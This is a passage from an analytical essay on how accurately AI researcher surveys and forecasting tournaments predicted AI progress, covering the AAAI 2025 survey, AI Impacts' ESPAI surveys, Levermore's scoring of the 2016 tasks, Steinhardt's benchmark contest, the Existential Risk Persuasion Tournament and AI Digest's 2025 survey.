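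Confident respondents were not more accurate either. Those who called themselves "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error of any group, 20.9 percentage points. Those who were "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5 points.

Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of large models misled people about the field's opinion. The companies that built these models attracted a lot of attention, and 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most cited research of the next ten years. Someone who follows the most cited papers and the liveliest arguments on Twitter will hear often from people who believe in scaling. The quieter majority works on other things, and some of them may not say what they think because they expect to be outnumbered.

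When a participant recalls that "everyone" had given up on neural networks, or a journalist writes that the field has embraced scaling, they are describing a perceived consensus. In 2022, active researchers misjudged their colleagues' current opinions by thirty points, and someone recalling a whole field's opinion from ten years earlier is unlikely to do much better.

A poll can correct a mistaken impression of what experts believe without showing that the experts are right. Outsiders in 2022 who wrongly believed that half of NLP researchers trusted in scaling would have been better prepared for the next four years than those who knew the true figure and deferred to the majority.

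### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025 the AAAI, the scientific association behind the 2008–09 panel, released a report on where AI research was heading (AAAI, 2025). AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked on seventeen topics from the summer of 2024. AAAI also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. More than half lived in North America.

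News coverage focused on the 76% who thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described this as the view of 76% of the 475 researchers on scaling up large language models.

Both parts of that description are doubtful. AAAI asked about current approaches in general, which include much besides language models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36% chose AI perception versus reality, according to the AAAI chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share chose the AGI questions, about 150 to 260 people answered the question behind the 76% figure.

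The sample probably leaned towards doubters. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University points out that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join a company investing heavily in them. A survey in which academics outnumber corporate researchers by more than three to one will miss many of these people. A poll of company staff would have the opposite bias.

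According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel wrote that current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, lacked a human-like memory for events and had gaps in causal reasoning. Stuart Russell, a panel member from the University of California, Berkeley, told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4. Current networks are large circuits through which information flows in one direction. Russell thinks that such circuits represent many concepts badly, so they have to be enormous, need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. As evidence, he noted that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs by steering them into positions that the programs evaluate wrongly.

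Another survey question concerned the methods needed for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered it estimated that at least half of the techniques would need to be symbolic. Nobody has defined what "half" would mean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis illustrates the difficulty. Claude, a trained neural network, helped find it and Lean, a traditional symbolic system, checked it, so supporters of either approach can claim the result.

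### Did scaling produce the later gains?

Events since March 2025 have gone against the survey's sceptical tone, though they don't clearly contradict its wording. Some respondents told Live Science that GPT-5 had never appeared because of the limits of scaling, but OpenAI released it that August. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad four months after the report, solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later. These results count most against the sceptics on long-term planning, one of the items on the panel's list, because a long proof requires it, although a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs have no bearing on whether a system can learn continuously or cope with the physical world.

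Defenders of the majority view reply that these gains needed more than scaling, which conventionally means training a larger network on more text with more computing power. The mathematical results came from reasoning models, which developers train further by rewarding correct answers to problems. Such a model works through a problem at length before it answers, and can discard attempts that fail. On this view, conventional scaling ran into diminishing returns about when Russell said it did, and companies progressed by adding something new. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* quotes Russell as saying that the huge investments in scaling had always seemed "misplaced" to him, because no comparable effort went into understanding the systems.

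The reply is a good defence of LeCun's narrow claim but a weaker defence of what AAAI's respondents said. In an interview that Barfield quotes, LeCun said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI, and nothing since then has shown him to be wrong. But reasoning models were already among the current approaches when AAAI's report came out. OpenAI had released its first in September 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its own in January 2025, and the report's chapter on reasoning cites DeepSeek's paper and mentions research on "large reasoning models". Much of what developers did next was to train these models with more computing power and let them reason for longer.

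It was already unclear in 2012 how much novelty "scaling" allows. AlexNet was an old kind of network made much larger, with dropout added. Most people would call its win in the ImageNet contest mainly a success of scale, and would say that experts had underrated what an existing method could do with more data and faster processors. A strict reader could object that scaling alone didn't win, since dropout was new. If small additions don't count against scaling in 2012, they shouldn't in 2025 either, but there is no agreement on how large an addition can be before it counts as a new approach.

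The word "AGI" causes as much trouble. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* calls the goal ill-defined and controversial. Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, have argued in *Nature* that AGI is already here, as Johnson reports. In March 2025, the month of the AAAI report, researchers at the same university found that people in a Turing test judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. If the four academics are right, machines reached AGI with methods that largely existed when AAAI's respondents called this unlikely. Most of those respondents would presumably answer that they meant something more demanding, such as a machine that learns a new job as readily as a person does.

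The statement also has no deadline, so the passage of time can't refute it. If AGI never comes, or comes through an approach nobody has thought of, the majority was right. The majority was wrong only if AGI arrives and people agree both that it has arrived and that scaling was the main cause. Even then, a respondent who ticked "unlikely" may have meant a 30% chance, and events with that probability happen quite often.

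## Large surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The AAAI's question about AGI had no deadline, so it may never be possible to score the answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks AI researchers for dates and probabilities instead. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, covers human-level AI and dozens of narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The dates forecast for many of the narrower tasks in 2016 have now passed.

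### Who takes part

AI Impacts writes individually to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. It drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the 2023 invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The rate was 17% in 2022 and 21% in 2016. These rates are low but normal, since surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get replies from about one in ten.

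The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 for about sixteen minutes' work. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the vague wording was meant to avoid self-selection by people with strong views about AI risk. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. It also means that most of the answers come from people who know the technology well but have seldom considered the question.

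Grace and her team looked up 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who hadn't, to see how the two groups differed. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, so the survey shares some of the AAAI poll's tilt towards academics. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about eleven years sooner than the others, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply. A representative sample might therefore have given a somewhat earlier date.

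### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts asks about each milestone in one of two ways, chosen at random for each respondent. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimate the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI). A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

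Either way, each respondent supplies three points. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a curve for waiting times whose density is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the number of years from the survey, k sets the curve's shape and θ stretches it in time. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.5 approximates these answers, reaching the three probabilities after 4.8, 19.5 and 51.6 years. An answer of "never" counts as 100 million years.

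Finally, the analysts average the curves by taking the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The survey's headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%.

In the 2023 survey, the mean probability researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving by 2027 was 10%. That average could mean that most researchers thought this slightly possible or that a few were sure of it.

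The way responses are processed also affects the forecast dates. Levermore, whose scoring of the 2016 survey is described below, gives that survey's HLMI forecast as 2056, because the median direct answer in the fixed-probabilities version was 40 years. Averaging the fitted curves from both versions gives 2061. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's forecast from 2059 to 2060, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the journal article.

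### The dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts also asks when "full automation of labour" will be feasible, meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

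Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved only one year earlier, although GPT-3 came out in that time. It moved another thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out.

The shift reflects a real change in researchers' views rather than the change in the sample. In 2023, respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the new venues. A statistical test on the fixed-probabilities answers also showed that a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001).

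Their forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 dates moving earlier and 11 later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates. The largest revision was therefore to the forecast for the most distant event, about which respondents had the least evidence.

Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Their forecasts for when high-level machine intelligence will arrive range over many decades, but only 10% of those asked in 2023 thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

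A separate team surveyed nearly the same population in late 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports that 524 of 2,652 invited NeurIPS and ICML authors took part. Their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, in line with the ESPAI dates of 2061 and 2060. This agreement is good evidence that the method measures a stable opinion, though that opinion may be wrong. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. This group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

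AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. By then, AI had already reached at least one milestone earlier than forecast. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in about 2054.

### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 tasks

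Levermore, a researcher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was the first to test the 2016 survey's accuracy. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), he judged which of the survey's 32 narrow tasks AI could do by February 2023. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the fixed-years version was ten years and had not yet passed.

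The survey was six and a half years old when Levermore assessed its forecasts. "Feasible" meant that a laboratory could do the task within a year, so he looked for tasks that respondents had expected to be feasible within five and a half years of the survey and that AI had publicly achieved by 2023. He then compared each result with the probability the median respondent had given for that point. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible, and he judged that ten were.

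To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each probability down to the nearest one respondents had been asked about, or up to 10% if it was lower. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten therefore counted as 10%. This put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The rounding probably made the researchers' score somewhat worse than they deserved.

His first version gave the researchers a score of 0.19. After a reader objected to some of his judgements, he changed two, and the score became 0.21. The copy on AI Impacts' blog still has the original figures. Both versions compare the researchers with two kinds of hypothetical forecaster: those who expected every task to take longer than the researchers had said, and those who expected every task to take less time.

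| Forecast | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The researchers' actual forecasts | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.29 |
| The same forecasts, shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 |

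(In the original, the summary and the main text give the two figures for a factor of 1.5 the opposite way round.)

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well at predicting both the general pace of progress and which areas would advance fastest. The conclusion about pace is reasonable, since the number expected, nine, was close to the ten achieved.

The second is weaker than it appears in the table. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that Levermore judged achieved, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly the researchers' corrected score. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but applying the researchers' own average expectation, nine in 32, to every task would have done just as well. Their views about particular tasks therefore added very little to their view of the overall pace. They look better against the shuffled score of 0.31, but that score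 comes from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

AI had advanced faster in writing text and code than the researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. These forecasting errors roughly cancelled out in the total.

### Disputed judgements

The reader who objected had been preparing a similar scoring and agreed with Levermore's overall conclusion, but the disagreements between the two show how much a score can depend on a few difficult cases.

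One of the two changes involved the strategy game StarCraft II. The task was to beat the best human players at least half the time, given only video of the screen. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best, so Levermore changed his verdict from achieved to not achieved. The change did not affect the penalty for this task, because the forecast had given it a 50% chance of being achieved.

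The other change caused the whole difference between 0.19 and 0.21. The task was to explain a game-playing machine's moves in a way a layman would find concise and complete. Levermore reclassified the task as achieved after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble and described an imaginary session of an Atari game. This is weak evidence, because a plausible description of a game can have nothing to do with why a program chose its moves.

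Levermore and a member of AI Impacts also disagreed about whether AI could already write Python code to sort a list under the question's conditions. The question allowed the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The AI Impacts member argued that language models didn't qualify because their training data included sorting programs. Levermore replied that the restriction applied to what the system received when given the task, and he counted the task as achieved.

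He judged that AI had not achieved translation at the level of a fluent amateur, partly because three bilingual friends thought they could still do better than the software. He also counted the high-school history essay as not achieved, because he lacked evidence that ChatGPT's essays earned high marks. A teacher who marked one for another commenter gave it five out of nine.

If researchers gave a task a 10% chance, changing it from not achieved to achieved adds 0.025 to their overall score. They would have scored 0.24 if Levermore had counted the essay task as achieved, and 0.26 if he had also counted translation, slightly worse than if they had given every task a 50% chance. He was 90% confident that the true number of achieved tasks was between seven and fifteen. If the researchers had given all the doubtful tasks a 10% chance, the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34 across that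 range.

This range is too wide for a confident judgement of the researchers' accuracy. Levermore described the exercise as a quick blog post and thought it should move a sceptic only slightly towards trusting their forecasts.

### What ten years show

The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their target date in the summer of 2026. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance by then. Adding up the median probabilities by Levermore's method gives an expected total of about 18 tasks.

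Six of the tasks have outcomes clear enough to compare with the median 50% dates.

| Task | 50% date | What happened | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | None |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | Not achieved by early 2023 | At least a year too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | GPT-4 could do so in 2023 | None |
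| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Achieved by 2025 at the latest | At most two years too early |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | 2026 | OpenAI's Codex could do so in 2021 | About five years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Achieved in 2025 | About 26 years too late |

In the 2025 WMT translation contest, machines beat a professional translation in most language pairs, so they probably reached an amateur's level earlier. Whether they meet the essay standard is a matter of judgement, but few teachers would now dispute that they do, and Levermore thought GPT-4 met it when it came out.

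The Putnam competition is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. The median respondent to the 2016 survey gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2031.

Apart from mathematics, these forecasts are good. Most of the dates are within about two years of the event, much closer than the early forecasts for chess and machine translation. But I chose the six tasks because they have clear outcomes, and tasks that machines have done are easier to judge than tasks that remain undone, so the six are not a random sample.

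The table also leaves out most of the tasks that the researchers were very confident about. They gave nine tasks at least a 90% chance of being feasible by 2026, so about eight should have been feasible by then. Levermore counted only four of the nine as achieved by early 2023. The other five were telephone banking, folding laundry, StarCraft, the game Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of the Atari games after twenty minutes' practice. Even now, it may be hard to settle whether some of these were feasible. For example, no leading laboratory had much reason to master Angry Birds, so a defender of the forecast can always say that one could have done so within a year.

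With the essay, translation and the Putnam competition added to Levermore's ten, AI has achieved at least thirteen tasks, against about eighteen expected. There is a good case for adding several others, such as reading a text aloud like a voice actor. On this evidence, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were not too cautious about AI in general. They overestimated progress in robotics and game playing, and greatly underestimated it in mathematics.

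### The same question asked twice

The expected total of eighteen comes only from the fixed-probabilities version, and the fixed-years version would give a lower total. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance that AI could produce a song good enough to reach the American top forty gave a median answer of ten years. Those asked for the probability of this within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. Random assignment should give the two groups similar beliefs, so the second median should have been about 50%.

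In the 2016 survey, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was framed. Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put the date 40 years away, but those asked how likely it was in 40 years gave a median of 30%. In 2023, answers to the first type of question implied a 50% chance after 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

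The shift between the surveys is still real, because AI Impacts used both versions of the question each time. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But the date is much less certain than a headline of "2047" suggests. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

The effect is less consistent for narrow tasks. Of the ten tasks Levermore checked, five had later forecasts in the fixed-years version, three had the same forecast and two had earlier ones.

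The gap between HLMI and full automation is much larger. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, and full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. But respondents in all three surveys put it more than sixty years later. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

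Respondents may have understood the questions differently. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case first may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have pictured employers replacing their staff, although the question asked only about feasibility.

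The occupations they named now look like poor choices. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Three years later, programming and mathematics are among the fields that AI has changed most.

A third estimate of when human-level AI will arrive came from asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, or 2042. This is close to the HLMI forecast and more than seventy years before the one for full automation, so most of the evidence within the survey favours the earlier dates. Those dates could still be wrong, because people who misjudge how much remains to be done will make related errors in all their estimates.

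In the 2023 survey, 206 respondents gave at least one set of answers in which the chance of having reached a milestone fell for later dates. This is impossible, because anything that happens within ten years has also happened within twenty. The analysts removed these answers.

### Forecasting what has already happened

The reader who had challenged Levermore's judgements thought the 2022 survey looked much worse than the 2016 one. Respondents still estimated that several tasks were about five years away, but ChatGPT could do them a few months later. They also gave future dates for at least one task that AI had already mastered. The reader suspected the good result for 2016 had been luck.

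The survey's design caused part of the error. AI Impacts kept old tasks on the list whether or not AI had achieved them, to compare answers across years, and asked how many years each would take. Respondents who knew that a task was done could answer zero, but they couldn't give a past date to offset other respondents' future dates. A gamma curve can't represent past dates either. The average for a finished task will therefore lie in the future if even a few respondents don't know it is finished.

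This explanation is incomplete, because the median answers for many of the tasks that Levermore counted as achieved were also above zero. For each of these tasks, at least half of the respondents must have been unaware of the achievement or have set a higher standard than he did. Someone who works on computer vision, for example, may not follow translation or robotics.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

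In December 2024 Tom Adamczewski examined how much the 2023 results depended on the analysts' choices. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points, and found this made little difference. He also took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, though he accepted that either was reasonable.

The more important change in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* was to combine the questions about tasks and occupations. Journalists and researchers had quoted the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than the one for full automation, although nothing in the data makes it more trustworthy. The paper also recommends summarising a forecast curve by two points rather than by its median year, and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 that automating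 all tasks or occupations will be feasible.

The same survey can therefore yield a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048. The second summary represents the responses more fairly because it includes answers that most reports left out. But it blends two sets of answers that contradict each other, and a forecaster still has to decide which set to believe.

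## Forecasting tournaments and panels with scored results

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys. Their organisers ask questions whose answers will be known within a few years, usually reward accuracy, and publish the scores. Since 2021, researchers have run four such exercises that included questions about AI and now have results. The participants ranged from leading professors to newsletter readers, so the results also give some evidence about who forecasts AI best.

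### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The MATH test uses problems from school mathematics competitions and requires a program to produce its own answer instead of picking one from a list. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The third test involved recognizing actions in short videos, and the fourth involved classifying images altered to fool the program. Each test had a prize fund of $5,000, or about $80 per participant.

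| Test | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) concludes that the forecasters did poorly and underestimated progress. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% confidence ranges. If the four tests were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more only about one time in twenty.

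The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics, on the day the forecasts resolved, and it raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had waited a day, the crowd's 12.7% would have been too high, but its forecasts for later years would still have been too low. The crowd expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked a similar question on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, and it resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

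Steinhardt himself was surprised in 2021 that the crowd expected a score above 50% by 2025. He doubted that small prizes explained the error. He had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. For MATH, he estimated that better ways of combining many attempts at a problem might add 8 percentage points, more training data about 5, and better prompts for step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5. Allowing for the chance that some of these would not happen, he thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine.

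The actual gain was 18 points. He later estimated that about 11 came from OpenAI's GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and 8 from training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions, while a smaller amount of specialised mathematical text lowered the score by a point. He had forgotten that new models would learn from more data as well as be bigger. His forecast was close on the total and included most of the causes, though in different proportions. The results were at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he expected.

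Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and the Hypermind crowd. When he published his own forecast for MMLU, he said Hypermind's median of about 72.5% was too low, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

The ranking is based on two tests, and Steinhardt was one of the competitors. The 2022 tournament didn't ask about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against newer ones from Metaculus. However, the later results confirm that the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on both tests.

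This surprised him, because a year earlier he had guessed that most machine learning researchers would do worse than the Hypermind crowd. He suggests two reasons. Experts who volunteer for a tournament may be better forecasters than their colleagues, and people probably think harder about a number they have to submit, with a little money at stake, than about a casual remark. If he is right about effort, a field's informal opinion can be less accurate than forecasts from the same people.

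Part of the error on MMLU concerned GPT-4, which already existed but whose score was not yet public. One person who took part in both contests said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew the score many months before the public did. Bettors on AlphaGo's match in Seoul also lacked unpublished information about a system that already existed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

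The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, along with nearer-term events in the same fields.

Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI, 15 in long-run risks in general, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The other 89 participants were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, evidently by mistake, since the numbers for the separate fields add up to 80.

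Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and correct guesses about what other participants would say (called reciprocal scoring), according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Participants went through four stages and had to explain their forecasts to people who disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

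Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in the blog, thought that the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that only five AI experts answered one question about general AI and nine answered another, compared with about thirty superforecasters each time. With only five experts, the median can change a lot if one of them revises their forecast.

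The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. It counts 172 questions in total, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates. Four of the 38 were about what AI could do. QuALITY, in the table below, is a test of answering questions about long passages of text.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
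|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three tests, participants forecast a range of possible scores, so the probability they gave the actual result depends partly on how wide a band of scores counts as that result. The two groups can still be compared, because the same band applies to both. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios could be multiplied, and together they would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the results favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

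The Olympiad medal was the largest surprise. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six problems, worth 42 points in total. In 2022, when the participants made their forecasts, the best program had recently solved half of the much easier MATH problems. Two years later, programs from Google DeepMind scored 28 points at the Olympiad, one short of gold. However, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and the programs took up to three days on one problem. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Each scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

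A forecaster who had expected the rapid rise on MATH would probably have given the medal a higher chance too. Steinhardt's reading of the XPT data suggests that many superforecasters were not following the subject closely. In the first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't heard of Minerva, which had already reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough. They also underestimated the cost of training a model. Their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, but a 2023 leak put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

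The experts' lead on the AI questions did not hold across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

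Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

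Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made the specialists more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come as much from general optimism about their own subject as from superior knowledge of it.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, enough to move someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. A difference of 0.18 standard deviations would move them only to the 57th. But most participants underestimated AI, so taking the median could help only a little on those four questions.

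Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than individual participants. There is weak evidence that the participants' median forecast beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions were of a kind that favours such rules.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. On this evidence, good short-term forecasters were about as worried as bad ones.

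### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, invited readers to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. It recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and ranked participants on a leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 participants' forecasts.

The respondents were an unusual group. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, seventeen years before the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

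| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
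| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are good, although some of the agreement is accidental. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, matched the result because early forecasts that were too low offset later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in a July update, so scores from before and after aren't fully comparable. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks.

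The participants underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points. Some had assumed companies would not report high scores, since a model that does well at cybersecurity contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny. They overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score, partly because they expected companies to train models for a test that features prominently in announcements.

Revenue was nearly double the median forecast. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by a factor of about 4.8.

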